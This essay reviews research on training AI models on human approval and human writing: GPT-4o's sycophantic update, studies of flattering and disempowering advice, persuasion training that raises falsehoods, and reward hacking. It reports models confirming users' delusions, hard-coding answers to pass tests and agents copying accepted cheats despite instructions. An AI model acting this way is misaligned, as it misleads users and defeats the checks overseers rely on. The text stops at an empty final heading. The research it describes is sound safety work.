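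The results of OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

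The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same sort of evidence that seems to have pushed the model towards flattery. The testers applied a different standard, based on their knowledge of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and their own sense of what a good answer feels like.

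OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI withdrew the update but kept using feedback in training. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second account, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when users seemed happy. Neither account reports an experiment that changed only the thumbs signal, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that signal.

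### Advice that people rate highly

Experiments can test more directly whether people reward flattery that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or were thinking of doing. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another set described harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. Of the replies that took a clear position on these acts, 47% endorsed them.

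Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on a seven-point scale.

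| Outcome | Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | Imagined conflict, with its supposed author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that chose between the two versions by their ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologise. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see the conflict.

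Neither a colder, more machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply weakened the effect on their judgement, although they trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The forum's verdict is also only one standard, and it reflects the norms of its users. In the live chats, the chatbot had only the participant's side, and some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

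Some of the high ratings may also have been mistakes. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views. If they rated it highly for a balance it didn't have, they misunderstood what they were rating, and Bernheim and Rangel would set their choice aside for that reason. A thumbs-up is accurate, however, if it comes from someone who wants comfort after a bad day and knows that she is getting it.

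This way of discounting flattery doesn't require anyone to decide that people shouldn't want comfort. But it only applies to users who believed the chatbot was impartial. The ratings don't show which users believed this, so a developer would have to ask them.

### Ratings before and after acting on the advice

Participants in an experiment give their ratings within minutes, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has records of conversations in which people came back after acting on what the chatbot told them.

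In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated this potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life.

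Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A chatbot that has a hundred million conversations a day would still produce many of them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Claude distorted beliefs most often through sycophantic validation. Some users who suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them got replies such as "CONFIRMED". In conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on one side's account. It also wrote complete messages for people to send to partners and family, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait. Users mostly asked for this help, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom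 objected to the answers.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions at odds with their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

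This seems to show that ratings improve once people have seen the consequences, except when the advice has misled them about the facts. However, part of the pattern follows from how Sharma and colleagues detected harm. One of their main signs of a distorted action was the user expressing regret, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They could detect a false belief from how the user acted on it, even if the user expressed no regret. The figures therefore don't show how many of the people who followed Claude's advice regretted it.

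Such ratings can also affect later models through a preference model, which serves as the reward function in RLHF. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

They acknowledge that the high ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering by their definition, as when a patient trusts a good doctor. A woman who asks Claude to word a break-up message may have dreaded writing it and still be glad of the help a year later. Another may regret within the hour that she sent it. Their requests can look identical, so a classifier that reads only the transcript would give both the same rating.

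### Models trained to win over an audience

Companies also use language models to write for people who never asked for advice, such as shoppers and voters. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title comes from Alexander's essay on competition, tests whether training a model to win over such people makes it less truthful.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. It wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

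The table gives the results for this variant. The middle column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a checker, found that a text misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins against the original | False content before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
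| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that both models used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts. They had told the models to stay truthful throughout.

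The increases are real but mostly small. In the paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures came from different versions of the training. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so a model can become more popular without producing more disinformation.

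Approval probably failed to prevent these errors because the audience had no way of noticing them. One product description didn't specify what a watch case was made of, and the trained model described it as soft, flexible silicone. A news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. The audience saw the two messages but not the product description or the article. In Xing's terms, its attention to accuracy was close to zero, though it may have cared about accuracy and simply liked the version with more detail.

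The experiment involves less competition than the title suggests. Training consisted of choosing the more popular of two texts by the same model, which is similar to the choice made in RLHF, and no rival company took part. The result is therefore better evidence about training on approval than about markets, though a market would give companies a reason to train this way. The effect on popularity carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

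### Asking for ratings after the consequences

If people misjudge advice because they can't foresee its results, a developer could wait to collect ratings until the results are known, but that would often take months. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) simulates the results instead. A language model describes what would plausibly happen if the user followed the advice, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing this description. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones.

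The reporter might see a simulated week in which worried parents buy bottled water, the water company complains and the site has to print a correction. She would probably take back her thumbs-up for the chatbot that called her headline brave. But if the simulation also included five times the readers and a good bonus, she might decide that the correction was worth it. Hindsight improves her forecast but doesn't change her standard for a good week, which ten years of bonuses may have distorted.

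The method also assumes that the simulated consequences are realistic and that people will recognise harm when they see it. The second assumption is doubtful for users who come to believe in a conspiracy, since Anthropic found that they stayed pleased with the conversations that misled them. Similarly, if a chatbot talks a man out of apologising to a friend, he may lose the friend and take this as proof that the friend was unreasonable. To recognise the harm, he would have to see a simulation in which he apologised.

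The advice may also have changed the person by the time they give a later rating. Once Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, he would give Carroll and colleagues' system a perfect score. Hindsight is most useful when the advice is unlikely to change what people want and its results are easy to see, as when a shopper discovers that the watch case isn't silicone.

### Written tests of what users really want

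Developers can also write down what a good answer should do for the user and train the model to follow that, instead of relying on ratings alone. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks what kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can provide it. But if she has said she wants to become a better programmer, she would probably prefer some teaching.

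This is reflective endorsement, the standard that Frankfurt and Christman apply to people's desires, except that here the model predicts what the user would endorse. It would count against the reporter's flattering answer if, after calm reflection, she would rather have heard about the 37 safe taps. But Claude has to guess from one conversation what she would conclude, and in the cases that worried Sharma and colleagues, users were distressed or were asking it to confirm what they already thought. A user who talks things over with Claude every day may also do much of her reflecting in those conversations, and Claude would then have partly shaped her eventual approval.

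OpenAI relies more on what users say. Under its current Model Spec, models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is. An instruction is usually more informative than a thumbs-up. If the reporter writes "tell me what's wrong with this headline", the model doesn't need a theory of her deeper values to recognize that she isn't asking for praise. The approach also guards against models overriding people for their own good.

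Treating users' requests as ordinarily good evidence of their values assumes that people usually ask for what they value, but it allows for exceptions. Many of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study would be hard to classify. A user who writes "tell me what to say" has given a clear instruction, and a model that scripts everything the user says in a relationship has followed it. Someone has to decide when such a request is no longer good evidence of what the user values, and they can't decide this just by counting how often the user makes it.

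A written standard also has no effect unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. El and Zou's models became less truthful despite explicit instructions to be truthful. A prompt instruction is therefore not enough to maintain a minimum standard of conduct regardless of users' approval.

The evidence that models have improved is thin. Anthropic said in January 2026 that sycophancy had declined across generations of its models, but gave no figures and did not say which training changes were responsible. It also found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. That could reflect a change in who gives feedback or what people discuss, so it doesn't show that the models got worse.

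Cheng and colleagues' figures are more precise, but they come from models of GPT-4o's generation, which the companies have since replaced. Running the same questions on current models would show whether the 51% has fallen. That number alone would not be enough to judge the models, because the forum had found against the poster in all 2,000 posts, so a chatbot that disapproved of everybody would get a perfect score.

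## Learning from a society that rewards what it condemns

A developer who ignored users' ratings altogether would still have to train a language model on human writing. That writing contains a great deal of praise for honesty, and also many accounts of people who got rich, famous or elected without it. Some writers on AI compare humanity to a bad parent, who tells a child to behave well and then sets a bad example. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

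1. People say they value honesty, cooperation and one another's long-term wellbeing.
2. Their institutions often give money, power and status to people who act against these values.
3. AI systems learn from a record that contains both the professed values and the rewarded conduct.
4. A system that learns from this record is likely to adopt whatever conduct succeeds.
5. Reliable alignment may therefore be impossible until society rewards what it praises.

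Journalism is a small example of this if journalists praise careful headlines in their press code but newsrooms pay bonuses for alarming ones. On this argument, a model trained on everything journalists have written will learn to write the alarming headlines that earn bonuses.

### Whether people practise what they praise

Janezic and Gallego surveyed Spanish mayors in a small test of the gap between professed values and conduct. They asked each mayor to flip a coin and offered a report on the survey's results only to those who reported heads. Nobody could check a particular mayor's coin, but about half should have landed heads. If 70 out of 100 mayors had reported heads, for example, about 20 of the 50 who got tails would have lied. Janezic and Gallego found that a large proportion did lie, and that truth-telling was associated with a lower chance of re-election.

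Voters never saw the coins, so they can't have rewarded these lies. They may have rewarded a wider habit of dishonesty, or something else that the less honest mayors had in common.

Other research suggests that voters don't prefer liars. According to *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy*, the public still expects politicians to be honest, but a lie may have little effect on how people intend to vote unless something draws their attention to honesty. In the paper's own experiments, people were more tolerant of a politician who broke democratic norms if the scenario presented him as truthful. Voters seem to be failing to punish dishonesty rather than rewarding it.

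Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys on corruption from many countries. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people say it is common to get a job through personal connections. In the European Union, 68% agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan present such figures as evidence of values that majorities hold, but the figures mostly show what people think works. Someone who says that connections get people jobs may resent it. Asking whether bribery is justifiable comes closer to measuring values, and in Iraq and Lebanon fewer than half say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. The professed value is itself weak in those countries, so there is less of a gap between what people condemn and what their society rewards.

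Their figures on children show a wider gap. About 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, but UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. The two figures count different people, so the gap only roughly measures hypocrisy.

Even a clear gap between people's ideals and their conduct doesn't show what they value. In the bad parent argument, the professed ideal is the value and the conduct is a distortion. A cynic would say that people value success, and praise honesty because it makes them look good. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows both readings, so anyone who wants a machine to follow the ideals has to assume that people mean them.

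### Stories about good and bad machines

A model could read about misconduct without learning to imitate it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this for misconduct by AI, training models from scratch on different text about AI. Each of its 4,174 test questions described a situation in which an AI assistant could act acceptably or do something wrong but tempting, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, and they generated none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong action.

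| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The results support the claim that training text affects a model's behaviour, since removing ordinary discussion of AI made the model behave better. But they fit poorly with the rest of the bad parent argument. The best-behaved model was trained on the same web text as the first one, and extra documents amounting to about 1% of its training data were enough to outweigh that text's effect. Many of these documents described an AI that considered the wrong action and explained why it chose the right one. The difference persisted after the models were trained further as assistants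 and given a prompt asking for good behaviour, with the best-behaved model choosing wrongly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the first.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a much weaker effect. Its researchers trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, and another copy on the same number about bad AI. They then trained both copies, and a third that had read neither set, on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. The copies still differed in the expected order on the original questions, though by less. In conversations and in tasks where the model acted on its own, the two copies trained on the documents did not differ consistently. In some tests, both did better than the third copy. OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document makes the subject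 of AI alignment more prominent for the model.

If the effect of good stories fades with later training, the effect of bad ones may too. Both studies also varied stories about machines. A model that takes on the role of an AI assistant may treat those stories as descriptions of itself, but not stories about corrupt officials.

### Principles against examples

The bad parent argument is mostly about what happens when examples contradict principles. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a conflict in a fictional world where a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The model can either follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions cost, or hire the cheapest crew.

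Baines and colleagues first trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples of the job in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to follow the charter or save money. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to show a dispatcher breaking the charter to save money. This time, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

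In conversation, the second model endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so a developer who relied on asking models about their principles would have noticed nothing wrong. In a related experiment, a model often used ideas from the charter in its written reasoning to narrow the options, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

Examples outweighed documents whether the examples favoured profit or the charter, so the results don't mean that greed is easier to teach than fairness. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and replacing 2% of its examples with ones that favoured the charter cut this to 46%.

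Principles can still influence how a model interprets ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values because they had first read different statements of principle. In the shipping world, documents also gave some guidance where there were no examples. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, reading about the charter raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%.

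Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, and their invented world is much simpler than a real workplace. Their 164 examples also came after the documents and had the same form as the test. A novel about a successful swindler is much less like an instruction to an assistant, so the result is a clearer warning about training a model on records of a company's own staff's work than about training it on novels. If the news site trained a headline writer on the reporter's archive, training it on the press code first might make little difference.

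### Calling the shortcut permitted

How training presents rewarded misconduct also affects what a model learns from it. In reward hacking, a model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack in training also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, and that telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted reduced this other bad behavior.

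Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues studied a similar method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a small model on programming solutions that passed a test only by hard-coding the expected answer, and the model learned to cheat the same way. In another version, every training request explicitly asked for code that would work only on the given test. When that model later received ordinary requests, it cheated less and solved more problems properly.

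Another of their experiments used human writing. They took 24,000 exchanges from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and selected replies that were both persuasive and abusive. This data resembles the society in the bad parent argument, because abuse goes together with success. When they added a request for a very mean and disrespectful reply to each training example, the resulting model was less abusive when nobody asked for abuse, and slightly more persuasive.

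Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest why this works. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it misbehave in other ways, such as expressing hostility to humans. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples largely prevented this, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The instruction already makes the model more likely to produce such code, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour.

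Human writing often explains the misconduct it describes. A newspaper identifies fraud as fraud, and a novelist shows why a character lies. This might limit what a model learns from the misconduct itself. But the instructions in these experiments requested bad behaviour, and neither paper tested condemning it, as a newspaper does. Small changes in wording also mattered. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from flattering users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

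### An accepted cheat among colleagues

AI agents can also pick up misconduct from one another while they work, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could also see a record of what their teammates had submitted. The results below come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model.

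| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and nearly always rejected | 34% |

A single sentence about how grading worked led many more agents to cheat. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had neither this sentence nor any earlier work to look at. Warnings from honest teammates were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was marked as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

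Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. The accepted code also shows them how to pass a test that honest work always fails. This may be why many copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

This is the closest of these experiments to the bad parent argument, because the agents had a clear rule, saw someone profit by breaking it, and mostly broke it too. But the habit carried over only in some conditions. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation without seeing teammates' work, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, then disappeared on the next.

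Wichers and colleagues found that permission to cheat reduced cheating, while Vaid found that it increased cheating. Timing probably explains the difference. Wichers and colleagues gave permission during training and withdrew it before the test, while Vaid's agents could see that cheating was accepted as they worked. In both cases, models cheated more when their current instructions or surroundings suggested that cheating was allowed.

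Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow its colleagues and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another study found the reverse pattern, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Even so, these models behaved very differently although all of them learned from human writing.

### Whether society has to change first

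These experiments varied stories about AI, examples of the model's own job, and what agents saw their colleagues get away with. They show that models may follow rewarded examples over stated rules when the examples concern their current task. None varied how often dishonest people prosper in the text a model reads, so they don't show that reading about lying mayors makes a model lie. A more direct test would train identical models on texts that condemn lying equally but differ in how often liars prosper, then compare the models' conduct.

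Even if such text did harm, society wouldn't necessarily have to improve before AI could, because developers can add better examples and train models further. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial conduct in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement lasted when people tried to undermine it. Models would still need such training after society reformed, because archives would still contain newspapers from before the reform.

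The argument applies more strongly to the companies that train the models. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users liked it, although its written standard discouraged flattery. A developer could counteract every bad example in its training data and still reward a model for whatever sells. Some researchers therefore want to redesign institutions along with AI.

### A floor beneath people's preferences

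Kazeev and Phan propose changing the target of training without waiting for society to change. They argue that values and institutions reinforce each other. Where officials expect bribes, paying one is sensible, and people who have to pay come to see it as normal, which makes reform harder. An AI trained on local preferences would help people arrange and justify the payment, and so help preserve a system that many of the AI's users would like to escape.

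They want every AI system to meet four requirements whatever its users prefer, and they check each one against something other than approval.

| Requirement | What it is checked against |
|---|---|
| Competence | Results, such as whether a business plan produces a business |
| Factual accuracy | Reality, using measures such as forecasting scores |
| Honesty | The model's own estimates of what is true |
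| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone |

Kazeev and Phan argue that, above this floor, a model should adapt to local languages, customs and laws. It should also respect disagreements, such as those over individualism and collectivism or economic growth and conservation, where neither side has to violate the floor. But it should not treat the acceptance of bribery as just another local view.

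The floor would clearly rule out a headline from the reporter claiming that all forty taps had failed. "Is your water poisoning your children?" is harder to judge. It contains no false claim, but Kazeev and Phan also consider it dishonest to leave things out strategically to win approval, and the headline leaves out the 37 taps that passed. However, they would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch, and an alarming headline is partly a pitch for the story.

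### When the requirements conflict

Kazeev and Phan make competence the goal and treat the other three requirements as limits on how a model may pursue it, so a model can't be even slightly dishonest to get a better result. If it can't help within these limits, it can always refuse.

Making honesty a limit on the model's behaviour rules out lies, however much they would benefit the person who hears them. A doctor who exaggerates a treatment's chances of success may persuade a patient to keep taking it, and a model trained purely to improve patients' health could learn to do the same. Under the limit, the model may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would.

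Laws that require silence are harder to handle. Under the European "right to be forgotten", people can have certain information about themselves left out of search results. Kazeev and Phan's definition of strategic incompleteness covers this omission. They would have a model comply as narrowly as the law allows and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires false statements, the model should decline to discuss the subject. If a law requires the model to endorse particular claims and forbids silence, no answer meets all the requirements, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

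Kazeev and Phan also accept that complete honesty isn't commercially workable, because people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. They settle for a standard that is stricter than the surrounding society's but not absolute. For example, the model writes the pitch but doesn't invent a customer's testimonial. They insist that society affects only how strictly developers enforce honesty, and that the aim is always more honesty. But a model has to work at some particular level of strictness, and under this compromise that level depends partly on how much spin its users demand, even though Kazeev and Phan wanted to keep those preferences out of the minimum standard.

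### Whether the floor is neutral and legitimate

One objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are the values of one culture, the modern West. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from within a tradition. They reply that the floor differs from other values because each part of it can be checked against an external benchmark. Whether children's vaccines work doesn't depend on how many people believe they do, but Kazeev and Phan think a standard for gender roles could only come from adding up people's opinions.

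This is a good answer for accuracy, but an external benchmark can only show whether a model meets a standard, not whether that standard should override what people want. Someone could agree with Kazeev and Phan about every fact and still prefer a comforting falsehood. Ranking accuracy above comfort is a normative assumption, however many people share it.

The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They say it keeps an AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but it isn't clear which of the four requirements would do this. Accuracy would prevent a model from denying that beatings harm children, but lawfulness wouldn't condemn hitting them at home in the more than 130 jurisdictions that allow parents to do so. A ban on same-sex relationships would also meet their definition of the rule of law if a state enforced it predictably against everyone. They reasonably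 say that lawfulness doesn't mean approving of every statute, but rejecting the ban then requires a further moral premise, such as equal respect for persons, and no external benchmark supplies one.

Another objection is that nobody voted for the floor. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that training on aggregate preferences isn't democratic either, since it reflects whichever raters a company happened to pay. They would publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. A published floor is easier to contest than preferences buried in a model's training. But they also say that no new institution is needed, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already serve this purpose. People who can object to a rule but have no say in whether it changes may reasonably call it illegitimate, even if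 it is good.

Kazeev and Phan also argue that people with very different goals can accept the floor because it helps with almost all of them. They contrast it with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Nobody yet knows how to work that out, whereas developers can test a model's accuracy today. But if honesty helped everyone, society would have no trouble rewarding it. More plausibly, honesty helps people in general but makes some of them lose money or elections. Kazeev and Phan side with the general interest against those people, which may well be right but isn't neutral.

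The floor also leaves much of value learning unsolved. Suppose the reporter has two accurate headlines to choose from, one about the three failed taps and one about the council's plan to replace them. Neither violates the floor, so a model would have to learn from her and her readers which kind of story matters more to them. Its evidence would still come from ten years in which one kind paid better.

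## Asking people for their values in a form that leaves out slogans and means

We can ask the reporter which stories matter most to her, but people asked for their values often reply with a slogan, such as "the public has a right to know", or a means, such as "more readers". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to get past such answers. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, is intended to produce a target for training language models. A chatbot helps each person express a value in a fixed format, and other participants then judge which values are wiser in which situations.

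### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Both criteria affect her choice, but she cherishes only the intimacy.

To make this more precise, they ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. They call each answer an attentional policy, and call a policy constitutive if the person considers paying attention to that thing part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in a certain kind of choice. A "values card" lists the policies under a title and a short summary.

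This format can separate values that share a name. The paper has three cards for honesty, in which one person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misread her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself. An independent study, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), suggests that such differences are common. It analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

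### From a slogan to a card

In the trial, each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what a good reply should consider. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant.

If a participant gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask about similar choices, a personal experience or someone the participant admired. The chatbot was instructed to check that the policies were constitutive before drafting a card, which the participant could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues say that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

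One participant's advice to the girl began "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and ended by calling abortion murder. The chatbot asked the participant for a personal experience, and she cited the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. She now thought about how others would feel, and looked to the Bible for guidance.

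The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where the beliefs guide a decision.

She approved of the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She objected again, and it said the card was meant to guide ChatGPT's conversations with her. She then accepted the card, but still "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted it.

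That assurance was misleading. *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the method, says the goal is one model that works for everybody. The card in the published transcript leaves out her condition, so it calls for ChatGPT to do something she had twice refused to support.

### Which value is wiser

The next step is to connect the cards. The paper defines one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with a further concern.

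People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most participants agreed and few thought the opposite, the researchers added an edge to the graph from the less wise value to the wiser one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

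"Religious Adherence" ended up in the religion part of the graph, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a further move away from ideology. But the participant had started from a rule that she thought bound everyone, and someone who believes abortion is murder might not accept that a girl's conscience should settle the matter. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report what this participant thought of the winning value.

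In the parenting case, participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". According to the story, the parent had wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and curiosity could drive both more powerfully. If so, discipline was a means to achievement, and the filter should have removed it. Whether curiosity works better is also partly a factual question, which a vote can't settle.

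The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating a low-ranked one. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. In the standard version, each value passes 85% of its score to the value that beat it, so B, A and D score in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57. D comes first even if far more people voted for A over B than for D over A.

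Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this will rank expert knowledge highly without anyone having to choose the experts. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is encouraging, though it concerns only one value, which came up in 22% of the conversations.

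### What the trial measured

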